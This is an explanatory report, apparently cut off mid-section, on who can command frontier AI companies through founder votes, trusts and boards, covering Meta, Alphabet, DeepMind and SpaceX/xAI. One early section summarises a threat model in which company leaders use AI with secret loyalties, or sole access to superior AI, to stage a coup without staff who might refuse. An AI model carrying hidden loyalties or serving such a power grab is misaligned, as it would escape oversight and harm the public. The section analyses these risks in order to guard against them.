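# Who can command a frontier AI company: founder votes, trusts and boards

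## How authority runs through a company and what commanding one means

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In late 2026 the leading American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Each has shareholders, a board of directors and a chief executive, but they divide power among these in very different ways. Meta and SpaceX each have one founder who holds most of the votes, and Alphabet has two founders who together hold most of them. A nonprofit appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, while a trust and seven co-founders share control of Anthropic.

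These arrangements matter because they may let one or a few insiders command the whole firm. An insider is a founder, executive, director or other person whose power over the firm comes from a position inside it. Insiders command the firm if they can decide how its money, computers, staff and models are used, whether by legal right or in practice.

### From shareholders to staff

In an ordinary American corporation, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive directs the staff and assets. Most of the firms above are Delaware corporations (SpaceX moved to Texas in 2024). Under the default rules in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting and the candidates with the most votes win, so someone with more than half the votes can normally fill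 every seat up for election. Under *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a majority of the votes is usually also enough to remove a director without cause. An exception that matters for AI firms is that when a particular class of shares elects a director, only the holders of that class can remove that director without cause.

The board, not the shareholders, runs the company, either directly or by directing others. A shareholder with 90% of the votes has no legal right to order a data center shut down and has to find directors who will give the order. A single director has no such right either, because a board acts by voting. Boards leave most decisions to the chief executive, who can give thousands of orders that no director sees.

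A company can change much of this in its certificate of incorporation, or charter, the founding document it files with the state. A charter can give some of the board's powers to other people, or give one director more votes than another. It can also separate shareholders' votes, which determine who chooses the board, from equity, which determines who gains or loses as the company's value changes. The default is one vote per share, but a charter may give some shares ten votes and others none. Before SpaceX went public, Fortune (2026) reported on a letter from investors who objected that Elon Musk would have 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity.

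A listed company is a controlled company if one person, group or other company has more than half the votes for directors. The NYSE's *Listed Company Manual* exempts controlled companies from the requirement to have a majority of independent directors and from the usual rules on independent committees for nominations and pay. Nasdaq has similar exemptions, and SpaceX said in its preliminary prospectus, the *S-1/A*, that it intended to rely on them.

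Directors and officers also owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, meaning they must act with care and loyalty. Controlling shareholders sometimes owe one too. The duty limits what people in command may lawfully do with a firm, though courts usually enforce it only after somebody sues.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and so is OpenAI's business. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. PBC status widens what directors may consider, but it doesn't determine who chooses them. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance these interests, so the public can't enforce the stated purpose.

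### Why the question arises for AI firms

Founders have long dominated companies, and usually the other shareholders had the most reason to worry. The case for wider concern about AI companies rests on what their products might be able to do. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this case in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organization Forethought in April 2025. They observe that people who seize power over a country have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of those people instead, and inside a company it could do the work of staff who might object.

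Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes from there to a coup. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally. Someone with control over training could give a model a secret loyalty, which would remain in place when an army or ministry adopted the model. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that far surpasses everyone else's in areas such as planning, hacking and weapons design.

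Sole access is the route that bears most directly on company leaders. If a firm automated its own AI research, it might quickly pull far ahead of its rivals. Its leaders could then set a very large number of copies of its best model to work on a plan of their own, without the knowledge of the public and perhaps most of the staff. The paper lists the leaders of AI companies, along with heads of state and military officials, among the people who could attempt a coup. Its remedies include sharing access to powerful capabilities among several parties and auditing models for secret loyalties.

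The argument depends on three large assumptions. The AI has to be good enough to replace the people who would otherwise refuse. The firm's lead has to be big enough that governments and rival labs cannot answer with similar systems. That is hard to believe while several labs stay close together, but easier if one keeps its best models to itself. And an advantage in software has to turn into control over armed forces and territory. The paper is an argument about what could happen, and it does not show that any particular executive would try. But a company's structure is much easier to change before anyone has such an advantage than after.

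Two of OpenAI's founders made a similar point to a third in 2017. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise money for computers. OpenAI (2024) published much of their correspondence in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, while fighting a lawsuit that Musk had brought. It therefore had a stake in which emails it selected and how it described them, but the emails themselves are informative.

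On September 13 Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and the other three founders would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly." The board was to grow to twelve or more likely sixteen members, and at sixteen his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. The emails do not discuss how the rule for adding directors could have prevented this growth. Nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so once Musk had filled his four seats, any two of his appointees could have blocked every newcomer and kept the board at four to three. Musk did not expect it to come to that, writing that in his experience a single board vote is almost never pivotal.

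A week later Sutskever sent an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts," signed "Greg & Ilya." They told Musk that the structure under discussion gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Musk had said he did not want such control, but they answered that his conduct in the negotiation showed how much it mattered to him, because he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They worried that, whatever he intended at the time, he would choose to keep control as the company got closer to AGI, and they thought it a bad idea to build a company in which he could become a dictator if he chose.

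Sutskever and Brockman also rejected the idea that their ability to leave was a safeguard. Musk had apparently argued that it was their greatest power. They replied that the company would be much more important than any individual once it was on track to AGI, so a threat to resign would lose its force.

Musk answered nine minutes later: "Guys, I've had enough." He said that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay, and complained that he was otherwise paying for them to create a startup. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* later said that the talks failed because the others would not give him absolute control. Musk's reply suggests that he saw it more as a matter of commitment and money. The objection did not depend on Musk's character alone, since the email he was answering also asked Altman why the title of chief executive was so important to him and said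 that Altman's stated reasons had changed.

### Legal control and practical command

The people whose votes decide a matter have legal control over it. They usually also have practical command, meaning that the staff obey their orders, because employees, banks and suppliers treat a valid board decision as the company's decision. But it is possible to have legal control without practical command, or the reverse.

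A founder can have legal control of a company without practical command of it. For example, a founder who holds 60% of the votes but has not visited the office in years might replace the board, and the new directors might order a training run stopped. If the engineers who hold the passwords to the computing cluster think the order is a mistake and leave the run going, she lacks practical command, at least until the board finds other engineers or goes to court.

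Suppose a research director at another firm owns no shares and has no board seat, but he hired most of the researchers and they trust him. The board cancels his project. He asks his team to carry on, and they do so for two months, on computers the board believes are being used for something else. He has practical command without legal control, and although it may not last, two months could be long enough to finish a model.

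The closest real case is OpenAI's in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. The journalist Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, takes it as a sign that the mechanisms for overseeing AI companies may be weaker than they look. The episode is also in tension with what Sutskever and Brockman wrote about resignations in 2017, because the threat to leave proved powerful and helped the chief executive.

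Delaware law recognizes practical command to some extent. A person counts as a controlling stockholder if they hold a majority of the votes or have the right to choose a majority of the board. Someone with as little as a third of the votes also counts if they have managerial authority over the business and the combination gives them power equivalent to a majority of the votes.

Legal control is much easier to study from outside than practical command, since listed companies have to publish their charters and largest shareholdings. Practical command leaves fewer documents. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when so little has to be public.

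### Five test orders

"Control" is too vague a word to compare firms with, because the same person may be able to do one thing alone and need many others for another. It helps to ask who could carry each of five specific orders:

1. Keep the chief executive, or dismiss them.
2. Merge the firm with another, or sell it.
3. Move most of its computing power to a new project.
4. Keep a powerful model for private internal use.
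5. Override a safety objection.

The board normally decides whether to dismiss a chief executive, though anyone who can replace the directors can bring a dismissal about indirectly. A merger is harder because the board must approve it and, as the Open Casebook's *Shareholder Voting* explains, shareholders generally vote on such fundamental changes. Directors of a PBC also have more freedom to reject a buyer. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, describe a ruling of July 29, 2026 on directors' duties when they sell control of a company. Directors of an ordinary corporation must then seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders, while directors of a PBC must still balance all three sets of interests.

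Reallocating computing power within a company is an ordinary management decision. It needs no shareholder vote, and no board vote unless the board has reserved such decisions for itself. This is odd, because the allocation of computing power largely determines what an AI company will be able to build.

Keeping a model private is also a management decision, and it may be the hardest of the five orders for outsiders to notice. Many safeguards concern release. For example, OpenAI's safety committee can require changes to safety procedures and can even halt a model's release. That power does little about a model nobody plans to release, so much depends on whether the safeguards also cover internal use.

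The effect of a safety objection depends on whether the person who raises it can stop anything or can only advise. In 2015 Altman told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board to consent to the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Under OpenAI's current framework, according to Stokel-Walker, an internal group gives advice and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, though the safety committee can step in. It is less clear who has the final say at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for such decisions to go to the board.

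### The smallest controlling group

Each order then has a smallest controlling group, the fewest people whose agreement is enough to carry the decision. In a company with five directors who have one vote each, three can carry a motion if all five attend the meeting. Delaware's default rule requires only three of the five for a valid meeting, and a majority of those present decides, so if only three attend, two can carry the motion. The bylaws may lower the required attendance to a third of the board, which here means two directors, but then both have to agree. Two is therefore the minimum for a vote of the full board under these rules. However, the absent directors could have come and voted no, so three is the number to use when everyone is paying attention. Acting in writing without a meeting requires the consent of all five.

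The size of the smallest controlling group depends on the order. If the board has left the allocation of computers to the chief executive, he or she can move them alone, and it takes three directors to reverse the order once they find out. Boards can also delegate to committees, and Delaware allows a committee of one. A merger needs at least three votes on a fully attended board and then approval by the shareholders.

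If a founder holds 60% of the votes and can replace any director, the group needed to dismiss the chief executive shrinks to her alone, provided she has time to replace directors and can find new ones who will do as she asks. Her power over the computers is less direct. If the chief executive refuses to move them, the founder may first have to replace the board, and the new board may then have to replace the chief executive.

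One weakness of the count is that it treats people as independent. Three directors who owe their seats and fortunes to the same founder count as three, even if none of them would vote against her. The count also assumes that staff will carry out a valid order. It is best read as a measure of legal control, alongside any evidence of whom people at the firm actually obey.

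## Supervoting shares at Meta and Alphabet

Each supervoting share has more votes than a share sold to the public, so a founder can sell most of a company and still choose its directors. At both Meta and Alphabet, a Class B share has ten votes and an ordinary Class A share has one.

### How a small stake becomes a majority

Suppose insiders own a fraction b of a company, all of it in shares with k votes each, and everyone else has one vote per share. If the company has 100 shares, the insiders have 100kb votes and the others have 100(1 − b). Dividing the insiders' votes by the total gives their voting power:

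kb / (kb + 1 − b)

They have a majority if kb is greater than 1 − b, which is the same as:

b > 1 / (k + 1)

Insiders need more than half of a company's shares to hold a majority of the votes when every share carries one vote, but just over one eleventh (about 9.1%) when their shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one.

| Insiders' share of the company | Votes at one per share | Votes at ten per share |
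|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34% |
| 9.1% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 13.5% | 13.5% | 61% |
| 20% | 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 30% | 81% |

Non-voting shares lower the threshold further. If they make up a fraction n of the company and outsiders hold the rest in one-vote shares, insiders have a majority when b > (1 − n)/(k + 1), where b now counts only their supervoting shares. If half the company's shares are non-voting and k is 10, insiders need supervoting shares equal to about 4.5% of the company. A company can pay staff or buy other firms with non-voting shares without diluting the founder's voting power. Founders who receive non-voting shares can also sell them without losing any votes.

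Supervoting shares usually turn into ordinary ones when the holder sells them. This limits how much a founder can sell, because the founder loses ten votes with each ten-vote share sold, while the buyer gains only one. But the same rule gives more power to whoever sells last. If a founder holds 10% of a company in ten-vote shares, early investors together hold another 10% in ten-vote shares, and the rest are one-vote shares, the founder has 36% of the votes. Once the investors sell, the founder has 53% without buying any shares.

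A sunset clause reduces insiders' voting power the most. When the special votes end, every share carries one vote, so insiders' share of the votes falls to their share of the company. Someone with 13.5% of the company would go from 61% of the votes to 13.5%.

### Zuckerberg's majority at Meta

Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta and is its chairman and chief executive. On April 1, 2026, he held 99.8% of the Class B shares and 60.8% of all votes, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). The share counts in the same document imply that he owned about 13.5% of the company. For a stake of that size, the formula gives almost exactly the voting power he held.

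All of Meta's directors stand for election every year, and Zuckerberg alone has enough votes to elect them. He can probably also remove directors between annual meetings, because he has the votes and his holding companies have approved other matters in writing without a meeting. A committee of independent directors has the sole authority to recommend the board's own nominees, which gives it some say over who joins, but its members need his votes to keep their seats.

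As a controlled company, Meta doesn't need a majority of independent directors, but it has chosen to have one. The board counts eleven of its twelve members as independent. Several of them run companies that buy advertising from Meta or sell services to it, and the board concluded that these ties do not interfere with their judgment. Dina Powell McCormick left the board in December 2025 and now helps lead Meta Compute and another team in Zuckerberg's management. The stock exchange's test of independence concerns a director's ties to the company, and passing it does not protect a director from a shareholder who can replace them.

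Zuckerberg could convert about 111 million of his Class B shares, roughly a third, before he lost his majority of the votes. If Class B falls below half the votes, Meta's charter automatically divides the directors into three groups with staggered three-year terms. The sitting board assigns directors to the groups, and only the board can then fill vacancies. Other shareholders would have to win two annual elections in a row to replace a majority of the board, and directors whom Zuckerberg had elected would remain in charge until then.

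Most of the other shareholders want the structure to end. A proposal at the May 2026 meeting asked the board to move to one vote per share, and recommended a phase-out within seven years or another period that the board could justify (PRI, *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*). The proposal got 26.5% of the votes, according to *Meta AGM Results*, a tally in a corporate governance newsletter. If Zuckerberg cast all of his 3.42 billion votes against it, at least 78% of the other votes were in favor, based on the turnout that Meta (2026) reported.

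Director John Elkann kept his seat with 82.7% of the votes. If Zuckerberg voted for him, the same method implies that slightly more than half of everybody else's votes went against him.

These figures are estimates because Meta does not publish results by share class. Another proposal asked it to do so. A supporting submission published by ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors, argued that the disclosure would be modest and easy to provide. Meta's board replied that existing disclosures were enough. The proposal also failed, although at least 59% of the outside votes backed it. The board defended the voting structure itself by arguing that it lets directors and managers focus on the long term, and that the board provides independent oversight.

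### Spending on the metaverse and AI

Zuckerberg's plan for the metaverse shows how he uses his position when investors disagree. In October 2021 he renamed the company after the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets and glasses. Over the following year revenue growth stalled, costs rose and the share price fell steeply. In October 2022 Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, an investment firm that held Meta shares, published an open letter asking the company to cut staff costs by at least 20% and spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse.

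Gerstner got part of what he asked for. Meta laid off 11,000 people that November and more the next year, and Zuckerberg declared 2023 a "year of efficiency." But Meta kept spending heavily on the metaverse. Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets and glasses, had an operating loss of $13.7 billion in 2022, $16.1 billion in 2023 and $17.7 billion in 2024, according to Meta's accounts. In 2025 the division accounted for 18% of the company's $117.69 billion in costs, or about $21 billion, which is four times Gerstner's limit. Some of that went on smart glasses, which have sold better than the virtual worlds.

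A fall in the share price could push Zuckerberg to cut spending but could not make him drop the project. At a company with ordinary shares, investors as unhappy as Meta's were in 2022 could have threatened to replace the directors. There is no public sign that Meta's directors wanted to stop him, so the episode is better evidence of his power over shareholders than of what would happen if the board resisted.

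Meta now spends far more on AI. *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company expects capital spending of at least $135 billion in 2026 and has about $825 billion in future spending commitments. Free cash flow, the cash left after running and investing in the business, was negative in the third quarter for the first time in more than a decade. The board describes its oversight of the AI strategy as active. It met eight times in 2025, and its risk and strategy committee, set up that June, met twice.

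At Meta, unlike at Microsoft or Alphabet, the person who decides on AI spending also elects the directors who supervise it. Supervoting shares do not explain the size of Meta's AI budget, however. Microsoft has one vote per share and has also spent enormous sums on data centers, and Alphabet, whose founders do not run it, sold $84.75 billion of equity in June 2026.

### Which shares Meta is selling

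In October 2026 Meta announced plans to raise up to $95 billion by selling equity. The first part, about $35 billion, involves voting shares. Meta offered $22.5 billion of Class A shares through forward sales, in which the company agrees to deliver new shares later, and the rest as preferred shares that must eventually convert into common stock. For the second part, Meta plans to sell up to $60 billion of new Class C shares, which have no votes. It expects these shares to start trading in early 2027.

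Meta does not appear to have needed non-voting shares to raise so much without ending Zuckerberg's majority. Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*, reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion before he lost it. Given how many votes he has to spare, that figure implies a price of a little under $600 a share. At that price, if the whole first part became Class A shares, his voting power would fall from 60.6% to about 60%. If Meta sold all $95 billion as Class A shares, he would still have about 59%.

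The new Class C nonvoting stock helps Zuckerberg more over the long run. Meta used to offset the shares it gave employees by buying back others, and since Zuckerberg sold relatively little, the buybacks helped lift his voting power from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6%. Meta has gone four quarters without a buyback because it wants the cash for AI. Its stock-based pay came to $21 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Class C lets him recruit AI researchers and buy companies without diluting his control (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*).

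Class C shares also let Zuckerberg sell some of his stock without losing votes, which he has not been able to do until now. He has promised much of his stock to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, his philanthropic organization, and was facing a ballot measure for a one-time 5% tax on California's billionaires. Under the plan, every shareholder receives one Class C share for each existing share. Zuckerberg may immediately sell 20% of his Class C shares, worth about $20 billion at the price above. He may sell the other 80% only if he sells or converts an equal number of voting shares.

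Those limits came out of months of negotiation with a special committee of directors, and Gerut reports that the talks became so tense that its members discussed resigning. The committee had some leverage because the board had to approve a change to the charter before shareholders could. Under the old rules, Zuckerberg had to own an estimated 9.1% of Meta to keep his majority of the votes. With unrestricted Class C shares, he could have gone down to an estimated 4.5% by selling all of them and a third of his Class B shares. The committee's limit on sales stops him at about 7.8%, not counting further Class C dividends that depend on ambitious share-price targets. He also agreed to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years.

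On October 20, seven of Zuckerberg's holding companies, which together held 56.1% of the votes, approved the new charter in writing, without a vote by the other shareholders. In its *Information Statement* (2026), Meta told those shareholders that there would be no meeting and asked them not to send in proxies. Pension funds have sued, according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*, but the change will take effect on January 19, 2027, unless a court stops it. In 2016, Meta, then called Facebook, proposed a similar plan, which it withdrew during a shareholder lawsuit.

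### Alphabet's two founders

Alphabet has the same ten-to-one ratio, but neither of its founders can elect the board alone. In April 2026, Larry Page had 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, according to Alphabet (2026). Their combined 52.7% is enough to elect the whole board if they agree.

If Page and Brin fell out, each would have to seek support from the other shareholders, who hold the remaining 47.3% of the votes. If everybody voted, Page would need a little under half of those votes and Brin a little over half. Neither founder would gain control if the other left. If Brin sold all his Class B shares, they would convert to Class A, and Page's voting power would rise only to about 35%.

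The joint majority held by Alphabet's founders is also smaller than Zuckerberg's. They would lose it by converting about 70 million Class B shares, less than a tenth of what they hold. In practice they could convert a little more and still decide votes, because some shareholders don't vote. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require directors to win a majority of the voting power present at the meeting. In June 2026 turnout was about 91%, which gave the founders nearly 58% of the voting power present.

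Alphabet's Class C shares have kept Page and Brin above half of the votes. Google created these non-voting shares in 2014 and gave every shareholder one for each share they already had. About 5.4 billion were outstanding according to Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2026), about 45% of all the company's shares. The founders' Class B shares are only 6.2% of the company. If each Class C share had one vote, Page and Brin would have about 42% of the votes, even if they held as many Class C shares as Class B.

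The founders can sell Class C shares, and Alphabet can issue more of them, without reducing the founders' voting power. In 2026 Alphabet asked shareholders to approve adding 200 million Class C shares to its employee stock plan, according to Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary* (2026). FinancialReports' *Alphabet Inc. — Director's Dealing 2026* (2026) records that Brin held about 360 million Class C shares after giving some away in February. Including his Class B shares, he owned about 6% of Alphabet and held a quarter of the votes.

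Outside shareholders at Alphabet object as well. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* contains the text of a proposal almost identical to the one at Meta. The proposal got about 31% of the vote in June 2026. If both founders opposed it, more than 70% of the other votes supported it.

Sundar Pichai has run both Google and Alphabet since the end of 2019, when Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive and Brin as its president. Boardroom Alpha's *Alphabet Inc (GOOGL) 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists both founders as non-independent directors. They hold two of the ten board seats.

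Alphabet separates powers that Zuckerberg combines at Meta. Pichai can decide which project gets the computers, or whether a model stays inside the company, but he has about 0.002% of the votes and keeps his job only as long as the board wants him. The founders can threaten that job, but if they wanted computers moved and Pichai refused, they would have to persuade four more directors to join them or agree with each other to replace the board. Either is possible, but other people would notice, and the founders would have to stay in agreement until it was done.

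Their informal influence may be greater. Brin returned to work on Google's AI models in 2023. In February 2025, *The New York Times* reported on a memo in which he urged the staff of Gemini, Google's main family of models, to be in the office every weekday and said 60 hours a week was best for productivity. Brin was not their chief executive, but engineers might understandably pay attention to a co-founder with a quarter of the votes. Board records do not include requests of this kind.

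### DeepMind's bid for independence

The founders of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, tried to prevent any single company, including their owner, from controlling their most powerful technology. This is the best-known attempt to build a safeguard inside a subsidiary of a frontier AI firm. Most public information about it comes from journalists' unnamed sources, so the details are less certain than those in company filings.

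The first safeguard was the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which DeepMind and Google signed before the sale, according to a 2019 report by Hal Hodson in *1843*, a magazine of *The Economist*. One of Hodson's sources said the agreement put any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created under the control of an ethics board. Neither company published the board members' names, but another source told Hodson that they included DeepMind's three founders.

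DeepMind's founders then wanted something stronger. They spent years negotiating with Google over a separate legal structure for the company, Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2021. One idea was a legal form that nonprofits use. The founders reasoned that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

Google ended the talks, and in April 2021 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told staff that the effort was over. Olson also reported that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The reviewers would therefore answer to the same management as DeepMind.

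DeepMind had little to bargain with. Its parent owned all of it, could appoint its directors and supplied the money it depended on. According to its 2019 accounts, DeepMind lost £477 million and had £1.1 billion of debt cancelled. The founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept the company, its computers and its models.

Even if a contract had still bound Google after the talks failed, DeepMind could hardly have sued to enforce it while Google chose its directors. Google would have found it harder to get rid of an outside party with its own right to sue, or a share with a veto that Google could not cancel. DeepMind's founders seem to have wanted a safeguard of this kind, but Google had no obligation to grant one.

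In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of both. He now runs more of Google's AI than when he was asking for independence. He probably has considerable command over it in practice, but legally Pichai can overrule him.

### What studies of dual-class companies have found

Most research on supervoting shares is about whether they cost other shareholders money. That question is narrower than who can command a company, but the research gives some evidence of how people behave when others cannot remove them.

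For *Extreme Governance* (2010), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick compiled a list of American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002, which made up about 6% of listed firms. Insiders had on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity. Because votes and equity differ at dual-class companies, the researchers could estimate the effect of each separately. Relative to the book value of their assets, firms had a higher market value where insiders owned more equity and a lower one where insiders had more votes. A wider gap between votes and equity also went with a lower value.

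Weak companies might choose dual-class shares, rather than the shares making companies weak. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick tried to account for this by using features that make a company more likely to have two classes of shares but should not otherwise affect its value much, such as whether its name included a person's name when it went public. The resulting estimates were similar in size but statistically weaker, so it is not settled whether the shares cause the weakness.

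In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie examined how the money might be lost. They also used American firms from that period, and compared them by the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity. As the gap widened, investors placed a lower value on each extra dollar of cash the company held, presumably because they expected insiders to waste some of it. Chief executives were also paid more, companies more often made acquisitions that reduced their own share price, and capital spending added less to shareholder value.

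The finding on pay does not fit Meta, where Zuckerberg has a salary of $1 a year and receives no new stock awards. The finding on capital spending is closer to what Meta's critics complain about. The average insiders in the 2010 study had one and a half times as many votes as their equity would ordinarily give them, while Zuckerberg has four and a half times as many. If the harm grows with the gap between votes and equity, it could be worse at Meta than at the companies in the studies. But many of those companies were family firms and media groups of the 1990s, and it is a stretch to apply the results to a founder building data centers.

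However, newer data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, show that 41% of the companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares, up from about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 out of 31 did. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports Ritter's finding that, since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

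Ritter's results don't establish that supervoting shares improve companies. Founders of the most promising startups can insist on terms that others cannot get, so the companies with two share classes may have been better to begin with. Averages like this can also depend heavily on a few huge successes. Investors who expect a founder to waste money pay less for the shares at the start and may still earn a good return, so Ritter's results are compatible with the lower valuations in the 2010 study. Three years is also too short to test the main complaint about these structures, that they last too long.

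### Whether supervoting shares should expire

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel make that complaint in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They are willing to assume that a founder is the best person to lead the company when it goes public, but they argue that this becomes less likely every year as markets and technology change and the founder ages. Meanwhile, the founder tends to sell shares and so bears less and less of the cost of bad decisions.

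Bebchuk and Kastiel also explain why shareholders cannot rely on founders to give up their special votes. If one vote per share would make Meta worth $100 billion more, Zuckerberg, who owns 13.5% of the company, would gain $13.5 billion from the change but lose control. He would refuse if control were worth more than that to him, and the other shareholders would miss out on $86.5 billion. The smaller his stake, the less he would gain by agreeing. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that special votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders independent of the founder vote to extend them.

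Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani defend founders' control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). They argue that an entrepreneur may want control mainly to carry out a plan whose value investors cannot see, or that she cannot prove to them, rather than to enrich herself at their expense. If investors could dismiss her, they might do so in a bad year, before the plan had time to work. With secure control she can see it through, and if she is right, all shareholders gain in proportion to their shares. Goshen and Hamdani therefore think the law should leave business decisions to her and concentrate on stopping her from taking more than her share.

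The metaverse is a good test of the two positions because investors clearly did not share Zuckerberg's vision. On Goshen and Hamdani's account, that alone is no reason to take the decision away from him. People who bought Meta shares knew he was in control, and some presumably bought because of it. But while a plan is losing money, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is brilliant or mistaken. A founder can call either kind of plan a vision, and their defense of founder control includes no test for when the other shareholders have waited long enough.

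Bebchuk and Kastiel's proposal does address that. Facebook went public in May 2012, so a ten-year limit on its supervoting shares would have expired in May 2022, five months before Gerstner's letter. Zuckerberg would have had to ask the other shareholders for an extension that spring, while the share price was falling. Google listed in 2004, so Page and Brin would have needed their first extension in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT was released.

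Both sides of this debate focus on what shareholders gain or lose. Goshen and Hamdani's defense works best when a founder's mistakes mainly hurt the founder and investors who chose to take the risk. It is weaker if a founder might use powerful AI in ways that harm people who never bought a share. A sunset clause of the usual length would also do little to address that risk, because a ten-year limit at a company that listed in 2026 would leave its founder in control until 2036.

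## SpaceX and xAI under one controlling founder

Elon Musk has a stronger legal position at SpaceX than Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta. Both can elect the whole board. Meta's directors could still dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, although he could then replace them, but SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk. SpaceX has owned xAI, which develops the Grok models, since February 2026, so Musk's rights at SpaceX now extend to a frontier AI developer.

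### How xAI became part of SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and registered it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. It had given up this status by May 9, 2024, according to state records that CNBC reported on in August 2025. xAI did not announce the change, so its reasons are unknown. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose. The change affected what xAI's directors had to consider, but not who could command the company.

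In March 2025 xAI bought X (formerly Twitter), which Musk also controlled, for $33 billion in shares (Fortune (2026)). SpaceX bought the combined company on February 2, 2026, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion (Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026)). At the time xAI had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses (Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026)).

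xAI is now a subsidiary, so whoever controls SpaceX's board also decides who runs xAI. The arrangement has legal advantages for SpaceX. In The Star's *Exclusive-The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026), a corporate lawyer explains that a parent does not necessarily take on the old liabilities of a company it buys in this way. xAI's shareholders could also put off paying tax until they sold the SpaceX shares they received.

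SpaceX itself listed on Nasdaq in June 2026.

### What private ownership had hidden

While SpaceX and xAI were private, they did not have to publish accounts. The prospectus gave outsiders their first official look at the finances (Fortune, 2026). The figures below come from the June 3 version, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

The AI division, which consists of xAI and X, had an operating loss of $1.6 billion in 2024 and $6.4 billion in 2025. It lost another $2.5 billion in the first three months of 2026. Starlink, the satellite internet business, had an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025. Without the AI division, SpaceX would have had an operating profit of about $3.8 billion that year instead of a loss of $2.6 billion.

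AI, mainly data centers, also took most of SpaceX's capital spending, at 61% in 2025 and 76% in the first quarter of 2026.

The prospectus also disclosed that an xAI subsidiary leases computing equipment from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm run by SpaceX director Antonio Gracias. The three leases will cost about $20.2 billion over their lives. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments, which weakens the protection that buying xAI as a subsidiary was supposed to give. Gracias, whom the board does not count as independent, therefore helps supervise a chief executive whose company owes Valor billions of dollars.

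SpaceX had already pledged more than three-quarters of the expected proceeds from the listing, according to a June article in Fortune (2026). The money was to repay debt held by Valor, X Corp and xAI's investors, and to buy radio spectrum from EchoStar. That left less than $18 billion for expanding AI.

### Five seats out of eight

SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes for each Class A vote, the same ratio as at Meta and Alphabet, but its charter also has Class B holders, voting on their own, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up to a whole number. On a board of eight, 51% is 4.08, so they elect five.

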